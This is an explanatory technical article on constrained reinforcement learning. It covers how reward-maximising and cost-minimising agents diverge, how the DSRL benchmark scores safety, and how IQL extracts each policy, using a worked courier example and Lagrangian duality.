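# The reward-cost trade-off in constrained reinforcement learning: reckless reward seeking and overly conservative cost avoidance

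## What is being traded off, and how is it measured?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts learns to behave in ways that bring more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning, also known as safe reinforcement learning, adds a second number, the cost, which measures something undesirable, such as collisions, speeding or time in a forbidden area. The agent must earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost under a fixed limit.

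Reward and cost often rise together because the fastest way to finish a task tends to involve states or actions that incur cost. An agent trained only to maximize reward therefore tends to accumulate cost, while one trained only to minimize cost tends to give up reward, since doing very little is usually an easy way to avoid cost.

### An example: CarGoal1

CarGoal1 is a driving task in Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks. The car has two driven wheels and a third that rolls freely (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, *Safety-Gymnasium*, 2023). At every time step, the car's program receives a *state*, a description of the current situation, as a list of 72 numbers. Of these, 24 come from sensors on the car's body, such as an accelerometer and a gyroscope, and the other 48 are lidar readings that locate the objects around it. The program then outputs an *action*, which consists of two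 numbers between −1 and 1 that set the force on the left and right wheels. A *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, usually a neural network. An *episode* is one complete run of the task, in this case 1,000 steps.

The documentation page Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* gives the reward at each step as

r = (D_last − D_now) × β

where D_last and D_now are the car's distances from the goal at the previous step and the current one, and β is a scaling constant. Moving closer earns reward and moving away loses it. Reaching the goal brings a bonus, after which a new goal appears somewhere else. The area also contains eight hazards, patches of ground that incur cost when the car enters them, and one vase that incurs none.

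The simulator generates a new layout for every episode. As *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) points out, hazards often lie on the path to the goal and do not necessarily hinder the car. The quickest route can therefore go straight through one.

Ji and colleagues trained several algorithms on this task. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that ignores cost, averaged a reward of 32.57 and a cost of 58.91 per episode. A PPO variant that penalises cost, with the limit set at 25, averaged a reward of 14.57 and a cost of 9.84, which is less than half of PPO's reward and about a sixth of its cost. Some of that loss in reward was avoidable, because another algorithm they tested, RCPO, had a reward of 18.49 at a cost of 21.45, which is also within the limit.

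### The constrained problem

The usual mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution of starting states, a reward function and a cost function. A *trajectory*, written τ, is the record of one episode. R(τ) is the sum of its rewards and C(τ) the sum of its costs. The problem is to find the policy π that solves

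maximise E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ

where E stands for the average over the episodes that π would produce, and κ is the cost limit. The two signals have different jobs. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put it this way: cost determines which policies are feasible at all, and reward ranks the feasible ones. A policy with a cost of 5 is no better than one with a cost of 19 if the limit is 20 and both earn the same reward.

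One could subtract cost from reward and train an ordinary agent to maximise R − λC, but the designer would have to choose λ, the weight on cost, without knowing before training which policy it would produce. Of the two PPO policies above, plain PPO earned 18 more reward at 49 more cost, so it has the higher combined total when λ is below about 0.37 and the lower one when λ is above that. If these were the only two policies available, a designer who chose 0.3 would get plain PPO, with more than twice the permitted cost, and a designer who chose 0.4 would get the cautious policy.

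Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue more generally in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a designer cannot convert a desired level of safety into the correct penalty and check it before running the algorithm. A penalty that is too small produces unsafe behaviour, and one that is too severe may prevent the agent from learning anything. They add that a fixed penalty does not ensure safety during training, even if it eventually leads to a safe policy. OpenAI's announcement *Safety Gym* (2019) compares penalties with constraints using the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, frequent collisions can still be worth the fines. Under a constraint, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

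Constrained reinforcement learning still requires judgement, because someone has to write the cost function and choose κ. Critics have objected that a badly written cost function could produce an unsafe agent, just as a badly written reward function could. Ray and colleagues accept that cost functions have to be specified, but expect them to transfer between tasks better than reward functions do. A rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product may be useless for another.

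### Learning from recordings

PPO learns by trial and error, which is acceptable in a simulator but much less so on a public road. *Offline* reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of recorded behaviour, without new trials. Each record contains a state, the action taken, the reward and cost that followed, and the next state. The standard dataset for CarGoal1 has 1,671 trajectories, with total costs of up to about 120. The learner can combine good stretches from different recordings, so its policy can in principle be better than any policy that produced the data, but this can't be confirmed until someone runs it.

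Many offline methods rely on a *Q-function*, an estimate of the total future reward, or cost, after taking a given action in a given state. For reward,

Qʳ(s, a) = E[r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T | s_t = s, a_t = a]

where t is the current step and T the last one. The cost version, Qᶜ, replaces each r with c. Suppose that a hazard lies between the car and its goal. Full force on both wheels may have a high Qʳ, because the car will soon collect the bonus, and a high Qᶜ as well, because it will cross the hazard first. The estimate also depends on how the car drives afterwards, so every Q-function belongs to a particular policy.

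An *out-of-distribution action* is one unlike those in the recordings, such as reversing at full force beside a hazard when no recorded car ever did so. The neural network that represents a Q-function still returns a value for it, but that value is an extrapolation and may be far too high or too low. Because the agent searches for the action with the highest estimated reward, it favours actions whose value the network has overestimated. An online agent would try the action, receive less reward than estimated and correct the estimate. An offline agent can't do this, so most offline methods penalise or avoid unfamiliar actions. Errors in Qᶜ can also make the agent misjudge which actions meet the cost limit, so that it accepts an unsafe action whose cost is underestimated or rejects a harmless one whose cost is overestimated.

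In *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024) train two policies from the same recordings. The *reward agent* is trained only to maximise reward, and the *cost agent* only to minimise cost. Neither is trained using the cost limit κ, so changing κ changes whether their behaviour is acceptable but not how they behave.

### The DSRL benchmark

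DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning) is the standard benchmark for offline learning under cost limits. In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) recorded more than 75,000 trajectories from policies trained under a range of cost limits, across 38 simulated tasks from three existing suites.

| Family | Tasks | What the agent does | What incurs cost | Cost limits (κ) |
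|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 21 | Steers a simple robot to goals, presses buttons, pushes a box or circles (16 tasks); makes a simulated body run or swim (5 tasks) | Hazards and other obstacles, leaving a safe zone, moving too fast | 20, 40, 80 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | Moves a ball, car, drone or four-legged robot along a corridor or around a circle | Crossing a safety line, leaving a safe zone, moving too fast | 10, 20, 40 |
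| MetaDrive | 9 | Drives a car on easy, medium or hard roads in sparse, average or dense traffic | Collisions, leaving the road, speeding | 10, 20, 40 |

DSRL's second family uses eight of the 16 environments that Gronauer (2022) presented in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*. Its episodes last 100 to 500 steps, and most are shorter than those in Safety-Gymnasium. The third family uses the MetaDrive simulator. According to its documentation page *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, the reward consists mainly of progress along the lane towards the destination, and the simulator reports cost separately.

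Raw totals from such different tasks are not comparable, so Liu and colleagues rescale them. If a policy averages a total reward of R and a total cost of C per episode, then

normalised reward = (R − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

normalised cost = C / κ

Here r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest total rewards observed for the task. A policy's total reward can fall outside this range, so its normalised reward can be below 0 or above 1. (The full cost formula adds a small constant to C and κ in case the limit is zero, but none of the standard limits is.) A normalised cost of 1 or less counts as safe. Liu and colleagues put safety first when comparing algorithms, then compare the safe ones by reward.

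As an example, take the reward agent that Chemingui and colleagues trained on CarGoal1 with implicit Q-learning (IQL), a widely used offline algorithm. It averaged a reward of 13.68 and a cost of 26.05. Their raw and normalised scores for this task imply a reference range of roughly 0 to 40, so its normalised reward is (13.68 − 0) / (40 − 0), or 0.34. The normalised cost depends on the limit:

- with κ = 20, it is 26.05 / 20 = 1.30, which is unsafe
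- with κ = 40, it is 26.05 / 40 = 0.65, which is safe
- with κ = 80, it is 26.05 / 80 = 0.33, which is safe.

### What counts as safe

DSRL's main results give one cost figure per task, averaged over the three limits. This reward agent averages 0.76 on CarGoal1, so it would count as safe on that task, although it exceeds the tightest limit by 30 per cent.

This can happen on other tasks too. If a policy behaves the same way whatever the limit, its mean normalised cost exceeds 1 only when its raw cost exceeds about 34.3 on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, or 17.1 on the others. Both figures are 71 per cent above the tightest limit. Averaging can also fail a policy that satisfies most of the limits. A raw cost of 36 on CarGoal1 would satisfy two limits out of three but give a mean of 1.05, which is a fail.

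The averaging can also make algorithms that do take account of κ look safer. Chemingui and colleagues' own method, CAPS, switches between a reward agent and a cost agent according to the limit. Its IQL version is safe on 34 of the 38 tasks by the averaged score, but on 28 when they tested it at the tightest limits alone (20 for Safety-Gymnasium and 10 for the rest).

The constraint applies to expected cost, so individual episodes may exceed κ. For example, a policy that incurs a cost of 60 in a third of its episodes and no cost in the rest would satisfy a limit of 20, because its average cost is exactly 20. Luck also affects an episode's cost, particularly in the navigation tasks. Liu and colleagues note that a random layout sometimes leaves a clear path to the goal, so a car can score well at no cost without having avoided anything. Each score in their main results covers 180 episodes (three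 limits, three training runs per limit and 20 episodes per run), which evens out much of the luck but also hides the variation between episodes.

Ray and colleagues list several stricter definitions, including a cap on the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some level, a cap on the average cost of the worst episodes, and a separate limit for every state. DSRL's safety score measures none of these. A safe score also doesn't mean that the car stays out of hazards, since any κ above zero permits some cost.

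The scores are also somewhat better than a purely offline user could expect. Liu and colleagues tuned the algorithms' settings by running the resulting policies in the simulator, because they wanted to measure each algorithm's best performance. Someone with only recorded data would have to choose those settings without a simulator.

### Reckless and overly conservative policies

A policy is *reckless* if it exceeds the cost limit because its training gave cost too little weight or none. A policy is *overly conservative* if it stays within the limit but gives up reward that the limit would have allowed. Recklessness depends on why a policy exceeds the limit. If a policy was trained to respect the limit but exceeds it because its cost estimates were wrong, it is unsafe but not reckless.

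Whether an agent is reckless or overly conservative depends on the cost limit κ. On CarGoal1, the IQL reward agent has a cost of 26.05, so it is reckless at a limit of 20 but not at 40. The matching cost agent averaged a reward of 11.84 at a cost of 9.35. At a limit of 40, it is slightly overly conservative, because the reward agent gets more reward and also stays within the limit. At a limit of 20, the comparison can't show whether the cost agent is overly conservative, because the reward agent exceeds the limit.

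Settling this requires knowing the frontier, which is the highest expected reward attainable at each level of expected cost. The normalised reward can't replace it, because r_max can come from an episode with any cost, including one above κ. A policy that does as well as possible within κ may therefore still score far below 1.

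## Why do the highest-reward and lowest-cost policies lie far apart?

The reward agent and the cost agent would often end up far apart even if each found the true optimum of its own objective, though poor data or faulty training can also drive them apart. A small example with exact numbers shows why.

### A courier with ten deliveries

A courier has ten deliveries in a day, and one day is one episode. The reward is the courier's pay and the cost counts dangerous road crossings. For each delivery there are three options:

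| Option | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait at the depot until a colleague takes the parcel | 0 | 0 |
| Take the long route | 6 | 1 |
| Take the shortcut | 10 | 5 |

The reward agent takes the shortcut every time and gets a reward of 100 at a cost of 50. The cost agent always waits, so it gets a reward of 0 at a cost of 0. Each has the best possible score on the one signal it was given.

A courier who always takes the long route gets a reward of 60 at a cost of 10. Compared with this courier, the reward agent gains 40 in reward but adds 40 in cost, and the cost agent gives up 60 in reward to reduce cost by 10. The reward agent accepts any increase in cost for even the smallest gain in reward, and the cost agent gives up any amount of reward for even the smallest reduction in cost, so neither has a reason to stop when the trade becomes a bad one.

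Suppose the cost limit κ is 20. The reward agent is then reckless and the cost agent is overly conservative. The best policy takes the shortcut for a quarter of the deliveries on average and the long route for the rest, which gives an average reward of 7.5 × 6 + 2.5 × 10 = 70 at an average cost of 7.5 × 1 + 2.5 × 5 = 20. The courier has to randomise because a quarter of ten is not a whole number, for instance by taking the shortcut with probability 1/4 each time. Without randomising, the best plan is eight long routes and two shortcuts, which gives a reward of 68 at a cost of 18.

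Choosing between the two agents at random each morning does much worse. The reward agent can work on at most 40 per cent of days, which brings the average cost to the limit of 20 (0.4 × 50), and the average reward is then only 40 (0.4 × 100). Neither agent takes the long route, which earns 6 units of reward per unit of cost, compared with 2 for the shortcut.

### The achievable set and the frontier

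Each policy is a point on a plot with expected cost on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical axis. (Liu and colleagues, who created DSRL, use the same kind of plot for recorded trajectories.) The points of all possible policies form the achievable set, and the frontier is its upper edge.

Take any two policies, A and B. Before each episode, toss a biased coin, then follow A for the whole episode with probability α and B otherwise. The expected cost and reward of this mixture are

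C = αC_A + (1 − α)C_B

R = αR_A + (1 − α)R_B

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves along the straight line from B to A. The achievable set therefore contains the line segment between any two of its points, so it is convex. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) prove this for mixtures of any number of policies in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*.

The frontier therefore can't dip below the straight line between any two of its points. This makes it concave, meaning that each extra unit of cost brings at most as much extra reward as the unit before it. The courier's frontier rises from (0, 0) to (10, 60), gaining 6 in reward per unit of cost, and then to (50, 100), gaining only 1. The reward agent aims at the highest point, where the frontier is flattest and the last unit of reward adds the most cost. The cost agent aims at the left-hand end, where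 the frontier is steepest and removing the last unit of cost sacrifices the most reward.

Mixing also works with trained policies, such as the two PPO policies that Ji and colleagues trained on CarGoal1. Using plain PPO in 31 per cent of episodes and the penalised variant in the rest would give an average reward of about 20.1 at an average cost of 25, the limit they set, but the car would incur a cost of about 59 in the plain PPO episodes. A mixture with the same cost as RCPO would get a reward of about 18.8, slightly more than RCPO's 18.49. That difference is too small to rank the algorithms, but it suggests that RCPO's policy was not on the frontier.

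Randomising at each action can avoid such extremes. If the courier chooses at random once a day between ten shortcuts and ten long routes, a quarter of days cost 50 and the others cost 10. If the courier randomises at each delivery instead, the averages stay the same, but the standard deviation of the daily cost falls from about 17 to about 5.5.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that a policy that randomises at each action can always match the expected totals of a whole-episode mixture. Their proof uses the *occupation measure* ρ(s, a), which records how often a policy is in state s and takes action a. They work with discounted totals, in which a reward t steps in the future counts for γᵗ of its value, with γ between 0 and 1, and ρ weights each step in the same way. For finitely many states and actions, the expected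 total reward is

E[R] = (1 / (1 − γ)) × Σ r(s, a) ρ(s, a)

where the sum runs over all pairs of states and actions. The same formula with c in place of r gives the expected cost. The set of possible occupation measures is convex, so some policy has exactly the average of the measures of A and B. In each state, that policy chooses actions in proportion to the averaged measure. This differs from averaging the two policies' action probabilities with the same weights everywhere: if A reaches a junction ten times as often as B, A's choices count for more at that junction.

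Both totals are linear in ρ, so the constrained problem becomes a linear programme, as Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023) note. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) gives a linear programme for finding optimal mixtures of deterministic policies, each of which always takes the same action in a given state. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2024) shows that, under mild conditions, a problem with J limits has an optimal solution that mixes at most J + 1 of these policies.

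With a single cost limit, mixing two policies is therefore enough. For the courier, a vertical line at κ = 20 crosses the frontier on the edge between "always the long route" and "always the shortcut", so these are the two policies to mix. The best mixture includes the reward agent but not the cost agent.

### The price of cost

We can also choose between policies without a cost limit by maximising R − λC, where λ is the weight on cost. For each delivery, waiting then scores 0, the long route 6 − λ and the shortcut 10 − 5λ.

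| Price λ | Best choice | Total reward | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Shortcut | 100 | 50 |
| Exactly 1 | Any mix of shortcuts and long routes | 60 to 100 | 10 to 50 |
| Between 1 and 6 | Long route | 60 | 10 |
| Exactly 6 | Any mix of long routes and waiting | 0 to 60 | 0 to 10 |
| Above 6 | Wait | 0 | 0 |

The reward agent corresponds to a penalty weight λ of 0 on cost, and the cost agent to a λ so high that reward no longer matters. But an agent with λ = 0.9 also takes ten shortcuts, and one with λ = 7 also waits ten times. The choice changes from the shortcut to the long route at λ = 1 and from the long route to waiting at λ = 6. Changing λ without crossing either value has no effect.

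No value of λ makes the mix that earns 70 at a cost of 20 the unique best policy. At λ = 1 it ties for best with ten shortcuts and ten long routes, since 70 − 20, 100 − 50 and 60 − 10 all equal 50. An algorithm that maximises R − C could therefore return either of those instead. In the plot, maximising R − λC means sliding a line of slope λ upwards until it touches the achievable set for the last time. A line of slope 1 touches the whole edge between the two corners, while slightly steeper or flatter lines touch only one corner.

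Chemingui and colleagues train additional policies between their reward agent and cost agent by choosing actions according to Qʳ − λQᶜ, where λ is the weight on cost. They don't train separate Q-functions for these policies, so the exact trade-off each one makes is unknown.

#### Duality

The *Lagrangian* connects the price to the limit:

L(π, λ) = E[R(τ)] − λ(E[C(τ)] − κ)

For a fixed λ, the term λκ is constant, so the policy that maximises L also maximises E[R] − λE[C]. Let d(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy can reach. If a policy stays within the limit, E[C] − κ is zero or negative, so L is at least as high as the policy's reward. Therefore, d(λ) is at least as high as the best reward attainable within the limit. The *dual problem* is to find the λ ≥ 0 that makes this upper bound as low as possible.

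For the courier with κ = 20,

d(λ) = 10 × max(0, 6 − λ, 10 − 5λ) + 20λ

The Lagrangian dual function is 100 at λ = 0, falls to 70 at λ = 1 and rises to 120 at λ = 6. Its lowest value, 70, is an upper bound on the reward of any policy within the cost limit. The mix of long routes and shortcuts earns 70, so no policy within the limit can beat it.

When the lowest bound equals the best attainable reward, the problem has *strong duality*, or a zero duality gap. Paternain and colleagues prove that constrained reinforcement learning has strong duality if the reward and cost functions are bounded and at least one policy has an expected cost strictly below κ (*Slater's condition*). Altman had already proved a related result, under different conditions, for the linear programmes of problems with countably many states.

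Proofs of strong duality usually assume something like a concave objective, but expected reward is not a concave function of the policy. The proof here uses the concavity of the frontier instead. At any limit that meets Slater's condition, some straight line touches a concave frontier without crossing it, and the slope of that line is the optimal Lagrange multiplier. If the frontier had a dent, no multiplier would make the policies inside it optimal. This happens when the courier may not randomise. The best attainable reward is then 68, but the lowest bound is still 70.

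The theorem doesn't cover a ban on all cost (κ = 0), because Slater's condition would then require a policy with negative cost, which is impossible. It also assumes that the agent can use any policy. A neural network can only approximate some policies, but Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting error is limited. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, its occupation measure differs from that policy's by at most ε / (1 − γ), or 100ε when γ is 0.99.

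#### Why the right price may not give the right policy

Strong duality guarantees that maximising the Lagrangian with the right Lagrange multipliers gives the right value, but not that an algorithm doing so will find the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a monitoring task in which an agent moves between three places. The agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of places 1 and 2, and as much of the remaining time as possible at place 0. From place 0 it must move to place 1 or 2, and from there it can either stay or return to place 0. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability is optimal, because the agent then spends a third of its time at each place.

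Calvo-Fullana and colleagues then replace the two requirements with fixed bonuses for time at places 1 and 2. If both bonuses are below the reward for place 0, the agent spends half its time at place 0, which leaves too little for the others. If one bonus is higher than the other bonus and the reward for place 0, the agent stays at the place with that bonus forever. If all three are equal, every policy gets the same score, so even the right bonuses don't determine which policy to choose.

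An unconstrained problem always has an optimal deterministic policy, but a constrained problem often needs a randomised one. When it does, the correct Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight on cost, must make several policies tie for the highest reward minus weighted cost, and only some of those policies meet the cost limit.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by continuing to adjust the penalty per unit of cost while the agent is working. Suppose the courier's penalty rises after a day when cost exceeds the limit of 20, in proportion to the excess, and falls after a day below the limit. A day of shortcuts exceeds the limit by 30 and a day of long routes stays 10 below it, so the courier settles into about three long-route days for each shortcut day, with an average reward of 70 and an average cost of 20. The guarantee applies to the long-run average, not to the policy in use on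 any one day. If someone stops adjusting the penalty and keeps the latest policy, the courier will take either ten shortcuts or ten long routes every day from then on, which is one reason why training with an adjustable penalty can be unstable.

### Reward lost without any gain in safety

If we add a fourth option, a footpath with a reward of 2 and a cost of 0, the cost agent has no reason to prefer it to waiting, which also has a cost of 0. Its total reward could be anything from 0 to 20, depending on how it breaks the tie. If it always waits, it earns 100 less than the reward agent. It could earn 20 of that by always taking the footpath, without incurring any cost. The other 80 is a trade-off, because no policy with zero cost can earn more than 20.

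*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives an example of how this can happen during training. An agent can enter a second state or stay out of it. If it enters, it can take a safe action, which brings the reward, or an action that may incur cost. The best policy enters and acts safely, earning full reward at no cost. Wagner and colleagues consider an algorithm that works only on reducing cost until it can meet a cost limit of zero. It can do this by acting more safely in the second state, but also by entering it less often, and in this example it never raises the probability of entering above its starting value. An agent that starts out entering half the time therefore ends up with at most half of the reward it could earn at zero cost.

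The reward agent can incur needless cost in the same way. Suppose there is another shortcut, through a building site, with the same reward of 10 but a cost of 9. The reward agent is indifferent between the two shortcuts, so it always gets 100, but its cost could be anything from 50 to 90, and up to 40 of that adds no reward.

Giving a very small weight to the ignored signal would break both ties. Any positive weight on cost relative to reward makes the ordinary shortcut better than the building site, and any finite weight above 4 makes the footpath the best choice. The agents would still be far apart, but at the ends of the frontier rather than somewhere below or to the right of them. This works when the values are exact, but errors in estimated values could easily outweigh so small a difference.

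### When do reward and cost conflict?

Liu and colleagues (2022) call a policy *tempting* if it has a higher expected reward than the best policy within the cost limit. Every tempting policy exceeds the limit, because no policy within the limit has a higher expected reward than the best one. For the courier with κ = 20, any policy with an expected reward above 70 is tempting. A problem is tempting if it has at least one tempting policy.

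Liu and colleagues also prove that the best policy in a tempting problem has an expected cost of exactly κ, provided that the agent may mix whole episodes. Suppose that someone proposes ten long routes as the best policy at κ = 20. This earns 60 and costs only 10, so there is room to mix in the tempting policy of ten shortcuts, with probability

α = (κ − C) / (C_tempting − C) = (20 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 1/4

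The mixture has a cost of exactly 20 and a reward of 70, so the original proposal wasn't the best. The same calculation works for any policy with an expected cost below κ, so in a tempting problem every such policy gives up some reward.

The best policy within the cost limit κ also has no safety margin. Liu and colleagues found that altering an agent's observations to increase its reward was a very effective way to make it unsafe. This follows by definition for an agent that is already optimal within the limit, because any higher reward requires a cost above κ.

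Reward and the limit do not conflict in a problem without tempting policies, such as the courier's problem when κ is 50 or more. Liu and colleagues conclude that such a problem needs no cost signal, because an ordinary algorithm that maximises reward will satisfy the limit. This conclusion can fail when policies tie for the highest reward. If κ is 50 and the building site is available, no policy earns more than 100, so the problem is not tempting, yet a reward agent that goes through the building site has a cost of 90.

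One of their examples of a problem without tempting policies also needs correcting. No conflict can arise if κ is at least the highest expected total cost that any policy can incur. They say it is enough for κ to be higher than the largest cost of any single step, which would be true if the limit applied to each step instead of the total. A limit of 6 is higher than the cost of any one of the courier's original options, but ten shortcuts still cost 50.

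Raising the limit doesn't bring the two agents closer. With κ at 50, the courier's cost agent still waits all day and earns no reward. The conflict between the two objectives disappears completely only when one policy has both the highest reward and the lowest cost. A CarGoal1 layout with no hazards near the goals comes close, because the fastest route incurs no cost. Even there, a car that never moves also incurs no cost, so a cost agent could stay parked while the reward agent collects every goal.

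### A measured frontier

Nobody can calculate the exact frontier for tasks as complex as CarGoal1, but researchers can approximate part of it by training policies with different balances of reward and cost. Wagner and colleagues did this with an algorithm called SB-TRPO. At each training step, it estimates the largest cost reduction that a small change to the policy can achieve. It requires only a fraction β of that reduction and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. For example, if β is 0.75 and the largest possible reduction is 4, the step must reduce cost by 3.

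SB-TRPO was trained on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a target of zero cost and values of β from 0.6 to 0.9. In a plot of reward against the share of episodes with no cost, the resulting policies lay on a nearly straight line, with safer policies at higher values of β. Most of the other algorithms tested fell below this line or had negative rewards.

The trade-off can be steep. On a harder version of the car's goal task, raising β from 0.75 to 0.8 in one variant of SB-TRPO increased the share of cost-free episodes from 40 to 62 per cent, but the average reward fell from 5.9 to 2.3, counting any episode that incurred cost as zero.

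This result agrees with the theory, since a straight line is concave, but it is a weak test. It uses the share of cost-free episodes rather than expected cost, although the coin-toss argument works for both. The range of β is also narrow, and a short stretch of a curve can look straight. Results outside that range suggest that the curve does flatten. On the equivalent task for a simpler robot, SB-TRPO with β = 0.75 averaged a reward of 2.4 at a cost of 18, while CUP, which failed to keep its cost near zero, averaged three times the reward (7.2) at about six times the cost (110).

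The shape of the frontier determines how much policies between the two extremes can help. On a straight frontier, tossing a coin between the policies at its ends is as good as using any policy in between, but the courier loses 30 reward by doing this at κ = 20. SB-TRPO also learned online, and the best policies an offline agent can find may lie well below the line that Wagner and colleagues measured.

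## How does training on a single signal produce each agent?

The two agents in the courier example had the exact reward and cost of every option. An offline agent has only recorded data, so it must first estimate what each action leads to and then turn those estimates into a policy. Chemingui and colleagues do this separately for each signal. They learn a reward Q-function, Qʳ, and a cost Q-function, Qᶜ, from the same data, then extract the reward agent from Qʳ and the cost agent from −Qᶜ.

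Two algorithms are used to train the agents on a single signal: IQL, and a combination of soft actor-critic and behaviour cloning (SAC+BC). Both use discounted totals with γ set to 0.99, so a cost 100 steps in the future counts for about 0.37 of its value. A cost of 2 at that distance therefore counts for less than a cost of 1 now, although the DSRL benchmark counts both in full. Even with perfect estimates, a cost agent would not exactly minimise the cost that DSRL measures.

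### How IQL estimates values

Suppose a recording shows a car in state s taking action a, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′. Standard Q-learning moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards r plus γ times the highest Q-value of any action in s′. If that Q-value belongs to an out-of-distribution action and is too high, the error passes back into Q(s, a).

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace this maximum with V(s′), a separate estimate of how good the better recorded actions in s′ are. They train V by minimising the *expectile loss*

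L_V = E[ |ω − 1(u < 0)| × u² ], where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

averaged over the recorded states and actions. The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. The squared error therefore has weight ω when the recorded action is better than V(s) and weight 1 − ω when it is worse. (Kostrikov and colleagues write τ for ω.) If ω is 0.5, V(s) is the average value of the recorded actions. Raising ω moves V(s) towards the best of them.

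For example, if half the recorded actions in a state have a Q-value of 0 and the other half 10, the loss is smallest at V = 10ω, which is 5 for ω = 0.5, 7 for ω = 0.7 and 9 for ω = 0.9.

The Q-function then learns from V by minimising an ordinary squared error:

L_Q = E[ (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))² ]

This second loss averages over random outcomes. If IQL applied the expectile directly to r + γQ(s′, a′), a bad action that once had a lucky outcome could look good. Neither loss uses the policy or the value of an unrecorded action, so the Q-function is the same whatever policy someone later extracts from it.

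Chemingui and colleagues set ω to 0.7 for most tasks and to 0.5 for MetaDrive. At 0.5, V is the value of continuing to drive as the recorded drivers did, and extraction makes a single round of improvement on that behaviour. One round may not be enough when good behaviour requires combining parts of different recordings. On six maze tasks, most of which require such combining, Kostrikov and colleagues report a total score of 378 for IQL with ω = 0.9, compared with 125 for a method that makes only one round of improvement.

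### How IQL turns values into a policy

The *advantage* of an action is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), its estimated value relative to the benchmark for that state. IQL trains the policy π to maximise one of these averages over the recorded data:

reward agent: E[ exp(βAʳ) × log π(a|s) ]

cost agent: E[ exp(−βAᶜ) × log π(a|s) ]

Without the exponential factor, this would be *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions. The factor makes some recorded actions count more than others, and β controls how much more. Setting β to 0 gives plain imitation, and Chemingui and colleagues set it to 3.

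These formulas come from the paper. What follows from them is easier to see if the policy can represent any set of probabilities. The best solution for the reward agent is then

π(a|s) ∝ D(a|s) × exp(βAʳ(s, a))

where D(a|s) is the share of the recorded actions in state s that were a. For the cost agent, the exponent is −βAᶜ. An action that never occurs in the data has D = 0 and so gets a probability of 0.

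Suppose β = 1 and a state has two equally common recorded actions. Action A has reward and cost advantages of +1 each, so its reward and cost are both higher than the benchmark. Action B has −1 for both.

| Policy | Weight of A | Weight of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward agent, exp(Aʳ) | e ≈ 2.72 | 1/e ≈ 0.37 | 88% |
| Cost agent, exp(−Aᶜ) | 1/e ≈ 0.37 | e ≈ 2.72 | 12% |
| Trained on Aʳ − Aᶜ | 1 | 1 | 50% |

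A modest difference in advantage is enough to lead two agents trained on identical recordings to choose opposite actions. The reward agent gives A a weight e² (about 7.4) times that of B, and the cost agent does the reverse. A policy trained on Aʳ − Aᶜ weights both actions equally, so it copies the data. With β = 3, the ratio rises to e⁶ (about 403), and the reward agent chooses A more than 99 per cent of the time.

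In the same example, this kind of extraction makes the policy change more gradually as the cost weight λ crosses 1. An exact optimiser would always choose A when λ is 0.9 and always choose B when λ is 1.1, just as the courier switches route abruptly. With β = 1, IQL's exponential weighting gives A a probability of 55 per cent at λ = 0.9 and 45 per cent at λ = 1.1.

How far an IQL agent departs from the recordings also depends partly on the scale of its signal. Doubling every cost in the data leaves the lowest-cost policy unchanged, but it doubles Aᶜ and raises the cost agent's ratio of weights from e² to e⁴.

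### The same code with the sign reversed

Replacing every reward r with −c and running IQL unchanged would produce a cost agent. Its Q-function would estimate the negative of future cost, so maximising it would minimise cost.

Chemingui and colleagues train Qᶜ on the costs as if they were rewards, then negate the advantage when extracting the policy, instead of negating the costs before training. The two methods give the same agent when ω = 0.5, but may give different agents when ω = 0.7, because the expectile loss then weights high and low values differently.

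Suppose a car is deciding whether to approach a state where half the recorded actions led to a future cost of 0 and half to a future cost of 10. If IQL treats positive cost as reward, V gives more weight to the higher cost and puts the expected cost at 7. If it treats cost as negative reward, V gives more weight to the lower cost and puts it at 3. A detour with a guaranteed cost of 5 would look better than approaching if the estimate is 7, but worse if it is 3. A cost agent that reliably picks a zero-cost action on arrival would incur almost no cost by approaching, so the estimate of 7 would make it needlessly cautious.

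Chemingui and colleagues don't specify whether their cost expectile favors lower-cost or higher-cost actions. Their safety analysis assumes that Qᶜ is the lowest achievable future cost, which fits only an expectile that favors lower-cost actions.

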